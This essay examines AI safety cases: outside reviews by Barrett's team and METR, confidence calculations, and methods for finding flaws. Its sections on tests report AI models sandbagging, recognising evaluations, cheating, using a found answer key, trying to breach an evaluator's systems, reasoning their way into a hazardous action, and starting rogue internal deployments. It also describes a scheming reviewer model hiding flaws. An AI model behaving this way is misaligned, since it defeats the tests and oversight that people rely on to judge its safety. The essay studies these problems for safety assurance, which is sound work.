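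The review is modest evidence that outsiders can find important gaps in an AI safety case, and much weaker evidence for the Assurance 2.0 method. No equally experienced group put four months' work into the same paper without the method, and Robin Bloomfield, who helped create it, co-wrote the review. Some of the findings are breaches of CAE rules, such as attaching evidence to a claim without an argument between them. These breaches can make a safety case harder to check, but they don't make a model more dangerous.

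The reviewers also held the safety case to the high standard needed for a deployment, although it may have been meant only as research, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe. Leveson recommends this approach to counter confirmation bias, but it made a long list of objections likely. The reviewers do not report any changes by Google DeepMind in response. Their work took three months, and the company had limited its conclusion to the model's immediate successors within four months, so a safety case could be close to expiry by the time a review like this was finished.

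### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, has had much more contact with the developer. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic doesn't call them safety cases, but it uses them for a similar purpose, to support a conclusion about risk with claims and evidence.

The earliest was a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It assessed the risk that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that this risk was very low, though not entirely negligible. One of its main claims was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. The model writes out its reasoning as it works, which gives staff and monitoring software a chance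 to notice bad intentions, but this is reassuring only if training has not taught the model to leave such intentions out.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted copy of its report, an internal review, answers to written questions and calls with staff. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. Anthropic indicated in its reply that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

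This is the best example in these reviews of a challenge exposing a flaw that mattered. The company had been wrong, or at least too confident, about a fact that supported one of its three main claims. An outsider with only the published report could not have discovered this. METR discovered it by asking the company to confirm a specific assumption, then asking again.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. Its main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue misaligned aims almost by instinct, without writing anything down. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the overall conclusion.

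In early 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and explained two major disagreements with it. One was about evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without investigating this possibility in depth. METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In its own tests, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

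METR also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a staff survey. It reported that none of the 16 participants believed better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three of them had originally thought this likely, and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

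Anthropic revised the report within a week of seeing METR's draft. In its updated review, METR (2026) removed two of its eight significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic had, for example, stated more clearly which capabilities a model would need for sabotage. METR was still concerned about evaluation awareness and still objected to relying on a survey of 16 people.

### A conclusion that was right for the wrong reasons

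Anthropic also relied on a survey of 16 staff when it argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the model had done too well on most of the company's tests for them to show any upper limit on its abilities. METR (2026) judged in May that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

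Nevertheless, METR agreed with the conclusion. By then it had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field of research. If it had only had Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Its confidence in the sabotage report also depended partly on the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

METR thought that the model was safe enough in this respect, but that the argument for its safety was inadequate. A reviewer asked to approve the model before release would have had only that argument, without the reassuring weeks of public use. A review after release can therefore make a company's original decision look better supported than it was. Evidence from public use also comes too late if a model might cause irreversible harm in its first weeks of use.

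### Access from the inside

Anthropic had considerable control over METR's early reviews. It could check the 2025 review before publication, though it made no changes. In March 2026 it had a general right to veto publication. METR reworded one minor issue to protect confidential information and said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. Anthropic could still edit the text in September, when METR (2026) summarised its tests of a model called Claude Mythos 5.1.

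METR had more independence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies gave METR more direct access to private information than in earlier projects. Because METR wrote its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's argument, the companies did not choose what to argue or which evidence to present, although they still decided what METR could see. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which copies run without permission, but could not make them hard to shut down.

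In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six team members received company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to redact sensitive information.

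METR published two documents under these rules on 5 November. One, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This objection matters more than most of the earlier ones. A company sets such a threshold to learn when a danger is approaching, so a mistake about whether a model has crossed it could delay the company's response.

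The other document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed. In the 2025 review, by contrast, the redactions were small and METR thought them justified.

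Deeper access can therefore improve a review while making it harder for others to check. Barrett's team could publish nearly everything it knew about Google DeepMind's safety case, but it had no way to discover an error like the one about training pressure. METR could find such errors, but other experts cannot examine much of the evidence behind its latest conclusions.

### Flaws found and flaws missed

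These reviews add to the modest evidence that building and challenging a safety case exposes flaws, but they do not show how much the explicit argument helps. Google DeepMind had to write down a top claim before Barrett's team could object that it was too broad, and METR organised its reviews around Anthropic's claims. But METR might have found the error about training pressure by sending the same checklist to a company that had written no report.

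Most of the known changes were to documents, in which Anthropic corrected statements, clarified its reasoning and supplied missing information. The closest to an engineering change was Anthropic's response to METR's advice to avoid unnecessary training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models. By contrast, HSE's assessors, who could refuse a safety case, got an operator to replace six mooring lines.

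Reviewers also seem to miss things. Barrett's structured review missed four concerns found in its own first reading. Some of the issues in METR's final 2025 review were absent from an earlier version, so METR had either overlooked them at first or had not yet seen the relevant text. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

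These findings don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the documents contained. The number of issues in a review also doesn't show how good the reviewers were, since a list could be long because they were thorough or because the report was carelessly written.

Even less is known about whether reviewers would recognise an unsafe model. In all four of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk in question was low. If it was right each time, none of these reviews involved a dangerous model, and a reviewer who always agreed with the company would have reached the same conclusions.

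## How much confidence an AI safety case can support

Most claims in an AI safety case depend on tests in which a model did nothing dangerous. Suppose testers ask a model for help with a cyberattack 300 times, and it refuses every time. A model that helped with 1% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 if the trials were independent, because 0.99^300 is about 0.049. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the model helps with fewer than about 1% of such requests.

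After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound p on the failure rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. With a bound of 1%, a developer can't rule out nearly 10,000 failures in a million similar requests.

Aircraft certifiers have the same problem, so they rely on knowledge of the design as well as on tests. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express that knowledge as a probability that the software contains no serious fault, and use it to predict how the software will perform:

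P(no failure in n uses) = F + (1 − F)(1 − p)^n

Here F is the probability that the software is fault-free, and p is its failure rate if it has faults. Fault-free software never fails, so the first term stays the same however large n becomes.

Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a program has no serious fault, and expect a faulty version to fail once in 1,000 uses. A faulty version would pass all of 300 trials 74% of the time, so passing them all raises the engineers' confidence only from 90% to 92%. Their confidence that the program will survive another 10,000 uses is also about 92%, and nearly all of it comes from what they knew before the tests.

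In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be impossible to find comparable reasons for confidence in an AI system retrospectively. Its developer therefore has to rely more heavily on tests.

### Models that behave differently in tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Sandbagging breaks this assumption. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether specialists could detect it. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbagging models. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and judging all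 three honest ones to be sandbagging.

With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the investigators found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still got only two of the five right. Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct demonstration of the test task, the sandbagging models performed at full strength. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer making an inability argument needs to know what the model can do, and can measure that better by training it before the test.

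This remedy requires a correct example of the task the developer is worried about, because training on other tasks did not work. Such an example may not exist for a kind of attack that nobody has carried out. The red team had also built the sandbagging into its models, and a model that developed it on its own might be easier or harder to correct. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's note on AISI's findings, says that AISI had seen models sandbag when prompted to but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously.

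Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test results misleading even if the model hides no ability. It concerned METR in its review of Claude Opus 4.6. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models often recognise tests. For example, Anthropic analysed its models' internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a popular coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations with users. Models do not always say that they suspect a test. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 said so in about 9% of transcripts.

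The evidence is mixed on whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested. Anthropic found a similar effect in some scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers.

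In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of suspicion, because an obviously dangerous task could both arouse suspicion and make a model more careful. Suspicion can also make a model less careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and was probably expected to complete a hazardous pour, so it did.

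*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Running more trials does not correct for a model that behaves better in tests than in use. In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a safety case claims that a model schemes at most 10% of the time, and tests show a rate of 5%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use, its rate in use is 25%. Another million tests would only measure the 5% more precisely. To estimate the gap, a developer has to compare the model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in conditions that closely resemble real use.

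Such gaps can arise even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. AISI found that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 points on its scale depending on whether the user's prompt was a question. A test using only one kind of prompt would give the wrong score for the other.

These problems weaken good results more than bad ones. If a model breaks out of its isolated environment during a test, the developer knows it can, whatever the model suspected at the time. If it stays inside, the developer knows only how it behaves in that test. Barrett's team made a similar distinction when it rated Google DeepMind's results as weak support for claims about real use.

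Test scores need checking, even when the results are bad. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it, so its score partly measured something other than research. In another case, AISI had accidentally made a test impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The score alone would have shown only that the model failed the task.

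### How doubts combine

A safety case usually needs many claims to be true at once, so doubts about them accumulate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim in that part was that if a model made a new kind of attack possible, the developer would detect this and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, update its safety case within the next five, and withdraw the model within one more. Each of the three steps depended on a piece of evidence and a supporting assumption. A further assumption connected the steps to the conclusion, making seven components.

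If the components are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each. Seven components at 95% each give only 70%. To reach 95% overall, each would need about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues' illustrative figures, which put confidence in the evidence between 60% and 90%, gave about 20% confidence in the conclusion. A more cautious rule, which adds up the doubt about each component and does not require independence, gave zero confidence.

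Under these rules, a team that states more of its assumptions gets a lower score, so a careful safety case can look worse than a careless one. Barrett and colleagues found that making the estimates can still improve a safety case, because it shows which doubts matter most. They left open whether any practical method could provide the confidence needed when the possible harms are catastrophic.

Researchers have been trying to quantify confidence in safety arguments since the 1990s. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods. Three had no suitable example to work from. For each of the other nine, they reproduced a published example, altered it, and found a case in which the method's answer no longer made sense.

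One method of calculating confidence in a safety case gave 90% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst trusted the list of hazards almost completely, and 86% when the analyst hardly trusted it. Under another method, an argument about 21 hazards passed even though the evidence on one of them was very poor, because the good evidence on the others outweighed it. When Graydon and Holloway counted 19 of the hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, the argument failed.

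Most of the methods' inventors offered only an example with a plausible answer as evidence. The evidence for one method included an experiment with 31 students, and the evidence for another included a survey of 21 experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to approve a critical system without strong, direct evidence that they work. They also warned that readers may trust a judgement more when it is expressed as a number.

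To make the inputs less subjective, Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. Other people can repeat that procedure, but this doesn't make it accurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always returned medium confidence would be repeatable too.

Bloomfield and Rushby previously recommended calculating confidence in a claim by multiplying the confidences in its parts or adding the doubts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend this in general, because the results are always low and barely depend on what the argument is. Their new rules depend on why a claim has several parts. The table applies some of the old and new rules to a claim with three parts, where a reviewer has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in the respective parts.

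| How the parts support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related. | Add the doubts. | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent. | Multiply the confidences. | 61% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important area, such as a different hazard. | Take the average. | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim in a different, independent way. | Multiply the doubts. | 99.7% |

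The last row shows the value of independent evidence. But three sets of tests could all mislead a developer for the same reason if the model recognised each of them as a test. A reviewer who treated the three sets as independent would report 99.7% when the correct figure might be only 90%.

The new method does not help with the seven-day example. Each step there depends on the one before, so multiplication is the right rule and the answer is still about a fifth.

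Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have found the argument logically sound and dealt with the objections to it. An argument with very poor evidence on one hazard would fail at that stage, before anyone took an average. This is reasonable, but the number then depends on reviewers noticing the poor evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples, not with a record of systems whose safety later became known. They recommend it mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more work is worthwhile, which doesn't require an exact figure.

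One of their formulas is useful to a board even with rough inputs. If C is the board's confidence that the argument is correct, then:

Overall risk = C × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − C) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose a developer argues in a safety case that the risk of catastrophe is one in ten million a year, the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The board is 95% confident in the argument and thinks the risk would be one in a thousand a year if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000 a year, or 500 times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Even with 99.9% confidence, the risk would be about 11 times the limit. A board can therefore have a safety case for a tiny risk and still lack good reason to believe the risk is that small.

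### What a reviewer's acceptance is worth

A board rarely has a reliable figure for its confidence in an argument. It is more likely to have a reviewer's verdict, and the value of that verdict depends on how often reviewers accept unsafe systems.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems for review, of which 100 are unsafe. Reviewers accept 95% of the 900 safe systems, or 855. The table shows how the results change with the share of unsafe systems that reviewers detect.

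| Detection rate | Unsafe systems accepted | Chance that an accepted system is unsafe | Chance that a rejected system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.2% | 67% |

By Bayes' rule, the third column is the number of unsafe systems accepted divided by the total number accepted. For a detection rate of 50%, that is 50 divided by 905.

Before the review, each system had a 10% chance of being unsafe. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the unsafe systems, acceptance lowers this chance to 9.5%, so the board learns almost nothing. If they catch nine tenths, acceptance lowers it to less than an eighth of the original 10%. How often reviewers accept safe systems matters much less. If they accepted only 80% of them, the figure in the middle row would rise from 5.5% to 6.5%.

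The result also depends on how many of the submitted systems are unsafe. If half are unsafe, a review that catches 90% of the unsafe ones still leaves a 9.5% chance that an accepted system is unsafe. When most systems are safe, even a poor review can look very good. In an invented example from Bloomfield and Rushby, 33% of incorrect programs pass their tests, yet a program that passes is 99.5% likely to be correct, mainly because 98.5% of the programs were correct before testing.

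Nobody has measured how often reviewers detect flaws in AI safety cases. That would take trials using cases with known flaws. The sandbagging experiment is one of the closest attempts, because its organisers knew which models were hiding an ability. But its investigators examined models rather than safety cases, and Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a detection rate.

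A single detection rate could also be misleading, because a review team might catch nearly every badly chosen red line and almost no skilful sandbagging. Developers fix the faults they find, so the unsafe systems that reach a reviewer will tend to have faults that are hard to see. Adding a second team helps only if it can catch what the first one misses. Two independent reviews that each catch half of the unsafe systems will together catch three quarters, but two teams that rely on the same misleading test scores may catch no more than one would.

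### One condition or the sole ground for release

The harm done by a low detection rate depends on how a company or regulator uses the safety case. They may require an accepted safety case for release alongside other conditions, such as good security, working safeguards and a small initial release, or they may permit release based on an accepted safety case alone.

Suppose the other conditions stop half of the 100 unsafe systems in the example. If the safety case review catches a tenth of the remaining 50, 45 get through, only five fewer than with no review. But if the same review were the only condition for permission, 90 would get through, so a weak review does serious harm only when it replaces the other checks.

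This holds only if the other conditions stay as strict as before. If the people who check the safeguards relax because they know that a safety case exists, the other conditions might stop 40 unsafe systems instead of 50. The safety case review would then catch 6 of the remaining 60 and let 54 through, more than the 50 that would get through with no safety case. Haddon-Cave found this kind of false security in the military safety cases he examined.

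The example also supports giving more weight to a failed safety case than to an accepted one. If reviewers detect 50% of unsafe systems, more than half of the systems they reject are unsafe, though they also reject 45 of the 900 safe ones. To allow a release on the safety case alone, the board would need good reason to think the reviewers would have caught an unsafe system.

Very weak models are a partial exception. If only one such model in 10,000 is unsafe, the chance that an accepted model is unsafe is at most about one in 10,000, even if the reviewers catch almost nothing. But the board's confidence then comes from what it already knew about weak models, not the review.

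A board can also approve a small release and require new evidence before expanding it, much as aviation builds up confidence in a new type of aircraft while few are flying. This is reasonable only if any harm during the first stage would be limited and reversible.

Under current law in the EU, California and New York, developers do not need a government's permission to release a model, so safety cases are not the sole ground for permission there. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to making a safety argument one condition among several. Developers who sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a written explanation of why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable, but the office does not have to approve it before release. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of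 catastrophic risk when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on disclosure.

Company policies are stricter on paper. Google DeepMind, for example, requires internal approval of a safety case before the general release of a model that could pose severe risks. But if the company's other checks are weak, its own board's acceptance of a safety case may in practice be enough for release.

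## Which practices have the best support

A review is worth little if the reviewers miss most unsafe systems, so AI developers should adopt the practices from older industries that help people find flaws. Nobody has measured how much any of these practices would raise the detection rate for AI safety cases. The table ranks them by the evidence that they help, which can be very different from how widely they are used. The highest rating any practice gets is "modest", which means that people have used it to find important flaws in real systems, but without a comparison group.

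| Practice | Support | Main cost | Version for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent challenge | Modest | About four person-months for one outside review | Give outsiders access to internal evidence and answer each objection in writing. |
| Hazard analysis before the argument | Modest, but mostly from outside AI | Months of part-time work | Look for ways the model, its tools and its staff could cause harm before choosing a top claim. |
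| Checklists for faulty reasoning | Weak | Probably hours or days | Have two people separately check each step against a list of common fallacies. |
| Defeaters and counter-cases | Weak | Days to months | Record every doubt and the reasons for dismissing it. |
| AI tools that criticise arguments | Weak | Experts' time to sort the objections | Have several different models attack the safety case. |
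| Diagrams instead of prose | Mixed | Time to learn the notation | Give the board prose and let specialists use diagrams. |
| Templates | Very weak | Low, but the template may not fit | Borrow the structure and justify each step afresh. |
| AI tools that draft arguments | Very weak | Supervision, and less thinking by the authors | Limit them to routine text. |
| Formal logic | Very weak | Specialist labour and fewer readers | Use proofs for software, and keep the safety argument in words. |

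### Independent challenge

An outside reviewer is less prone to confirmation bias than the people who wrote the safety case, and less likely to share the misconceptions that went into the design. The best evidence for outside review comes from HSE's assessors, whose objections led offshore operators to make engineering changes, and from METR, whose questions exposed an error in Anthropic's account of how it had trained a model.

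In both cases the reviewers put specific objections to the authors and got answers. QinetiQ was also independent, but it approved the Nimrod work without reading the reports. These few cases suggest that independence helps little unless the reviewers study the evidence and the authors have to respond.

Neither HSE nor METR had a comparison group, so the authors might have found some of the same flaws by spending the extra time on their own checks. The four person-months that Barrett's team spent on its review could also have gone into more tests.

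Psychologists have also studied devil's advocates, people whom a group appoints to argue against a proposal. Groups with a devil's advocate have often made better decisions than groups given a single expert recommendation. These results deserve only a little weight here, because the experiments typically used business problems that took hours, while a safety case takes specialists weeks to understand. Colleagues may also dismiss an objection more easily when they know someone was appointed to object.

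### Hazard analysis before the argument

Most safety arguments include the inference that a team has dealt with every hazard because it searched adequately and dealt with every hazard it found. Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that an accident caused by an unidentified hazard would refute this conclusion. The argument can therefore be no better than the search. A team that writes the argument first may search mainly for hazards it already knows how to address.

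The most encouraging evidence is the Google pilot of STPA, but the engineers were judging the benefits of their own work in hindsight. The pilot also had no comparison team that spent the same five months looking for defects with another method.

A team has to define the system it is examining before it searches for risks. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, which usually contains the parts of the world they control. If the boundary is too narrow, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for risks they cannot influence. For a training run, a sensible boundary might include the model, its isolated environment, the company's network and the staff who can stop the run.

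Long, a doctoral student at York, thinks applying these methods to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. Safety engineers usually focus on harm from a system's intended use, so an AI developer also has to look for harm from deliberate misuse.

### Checklists for faulty reasoning

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues published a study that found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments. A fallacy is a step that may look persuasive but does not support its conclusion. Graydon lists the 45 by kind. The examples in the last column are hypothetical, except that Google DeepMind did leave "internal deployment" undefined.

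| Kind of fallacy | Number found | How it might look in an AI safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | A low score on a biology quiz supports the claim that a model cannot guide laboratory work. |
| Ambiguous language | 10 | "Internal deployment" could mean use by one research team or by the whole company. |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The authors leave out the runs in which the model cheated. |
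| Red herring | 5 | The authors cite the size of the safety team as evidence that the model is safe. |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The model refused dangerous requests in English, so it will refuse them in every language. |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The model failed a task without tools, so it cannot do the task with them. |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | Each safeguard works alone, so all of them will work together. |

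An average of 15 fallacies per argument suggests that reviewers should look for them. It doesn't show that any of the three systems was unsafe, since a correct conclusion can rest on a bad argument. The study also didn't test whether reviewers find more fallacies with a checklist than without one. Checklists therefore rank below hazard analysis, even though they address a problem found in real safety cases.

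The same project provides rare direct evidence of reviewers missing flaws. Graydon reports that two reviewers each overlooked fallacies that the other had flagged. Some disagreement is natural because one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies, but the oversights are still a good reason to have two people read a safety case separately before they compare notes.

A checklist can also consist of questions about particular kinds of reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes one such scheme by Yuan and Kelly. If a developer relies on expert opinion, for example, a reviewer might ask whether the experts tested the model themselves and whether they would gain from its release.

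Checklists take so little effort that even weak evidence may justify using them. The main danger is that reviewers will tick the boxes without thinking, like the military auditors whom Haddon-Cave criticised for checking only the process.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

Listing defeaters stops a team from forgetting its doubts. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how this works in their software. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a model was sandbagging:

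1. The reviewer attaches the doubt to the claim about the model's capabilities. It can be as vague as a feeling that something is missing.
2. The software treats that claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, including the top claim.
3. Someone investigates the doubt, for instance by training the model on the task and testing it again.
4. If the doubt proves correct, the team changes the system or the argument, or explains why it accepts the remaining risk. If the doubt proves wrong, the team records why, so that later reviewers can check the reasons.

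Some engineers go further and build the whole argument by eliminative argumentation, in which they try to list every reason the top claim could be false (its "defeaters") and refute each one. The result depends on the quality of that list, but Bloomfield and colleagues leave methods of searching for defeaters to a separate document. They explain and illustrate their method but do not test whether teams that use it find more flaws.

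The review by Barrett's team is the closest thing to a test on a real AI safety case. It left out four significant concerns that were in the team's early notes. A rule requiring the team to list every early doubt might have prevented this.

Authors can also make a safety case look well tested by listing weak objections, or "defeaters", and refuting them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why each defeater is on the list, the assumptions behind it and how much it could damage the argument. These records are most useful when the authors dismiss a defeater, because a reviewer can then audit the decision.

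Some of this work may duplicate the hazard analysis. Graydon and Lehman note in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) that published defeaters include ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which safety engineers should already have considered. They ask how much a list of defeaters adds to that analysis and at what cost. Such a list probably adds most when the defeaters concern the argument itself, such as doubts about whether a test measures the right ability.

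A counter-case takes more work than a list of doubts, but it can show how several doubts combine. A reviewer might accept both a slightly unreliable capability test and a monitor that misses some attacks. A counter-case could describe how a model passes the test by sandbagging and then exploits the gap in monitoring.

### AI tools that criticise or draft arguments

Large safety cases take a long time to write and review. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, where one safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A language model could read all of that in minutes and list possible objections.

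It is uncertain whether the objections would be any good. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments. Eight included a study of how well the models did, but none of the studies showed that the tools were effective. Some tested models on the rules of notations such as GSN, although the answers were in online manuals. Others tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written.

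In one test, a model looked for objections, known as defeaters, to 58 claims in a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. It fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found. But Graydon and Lehman warn that models may simply repeat published examples from their training data. Scoring a model against a human list also leaves out any good objections that people missed.

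Experts may not agree on which objections are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses two experts' ratings of 171 defeaters, or objections, that a model wrote for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. The experts separately scored how well each defeater described the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. For the reasons in the cruise control case, they gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), while chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, given how often each expert used each score.

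The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the two systems and three kinds of score, the values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. They are low partly because both experts often gave the top score, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Even so, a study of AI critics could reach different conclusions depending on which expert did the marking.

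Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to rate the defeaters automatically. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean that it matched the human ratings perfectly. But they trained it on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike, so it learned to imitate their shared judgement, and its F1 score doesn't show whether a highly rated defeater points to a real flaw. The software could still save time, because one expert spending 15 minutes on each defeater would need about 43 hours to rate all 171.

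The studies that Graydon and Lehman surveyed used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to how many flaws a model could find today. Current models still need a fair test, though, because a model can write fluent criticism and overlook the most important flaw.

The argument for using AI to criticise safety cases is stronger than the argument for using it to write them. A bad objection wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a plausible but false paragraph may end up in the safety case. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang tested models as authors on software for self-driving cars. According to Rohlinger and colleagues' summary, the output was "relatively good" but not enough for certification without human intervention.

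Graydon and Lehman also doubt that drafting tools would save much money, because most of the expense is in gathering data and thinking. Supervising a model is a different task from writing the argument, and nobody knows how well engineers do it. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing AI critics with the cheaper alternative of giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters.

A model that reviews the safety case for a closely related model may have the same blind spots as that model, and if the reviewer is scheming, it has a reason not to report a flaw. Using models from several developers would reduce these risks, but a company may be unwilling to show its confidential evidence to a competitor's model.

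### Diagrams, prose and templates

A diagram should make it easier to trace a piece of evidence to the claims that depend on it. The most relevant experiment comes from outside safety engineering. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004) studied a scheme that separates a claim from the grounds for it and from the warrant, the reason those grounds support the claim. GSN draws on the same ideas.

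Participants evaluated and explained the arguments in two articles of about 2,000 words each. The scheme helped with only one. Participants found the structures hard to produce, and they produced very different ones from the same text. An AI safety case may therefore look different depending on who draws it, and a board that sees only the diagram cannot tell how much its author has left out.

This was a controlled experiment, which most practices on the list lack, but its mixed result gives developers little reason to insist on diagrams. Comparisons of diagrams with text for other software engineering tasks have also had mixed results. Hobbs ran an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of a safety argument, but a change in structure would not by itself show that reviewers find more flaws.

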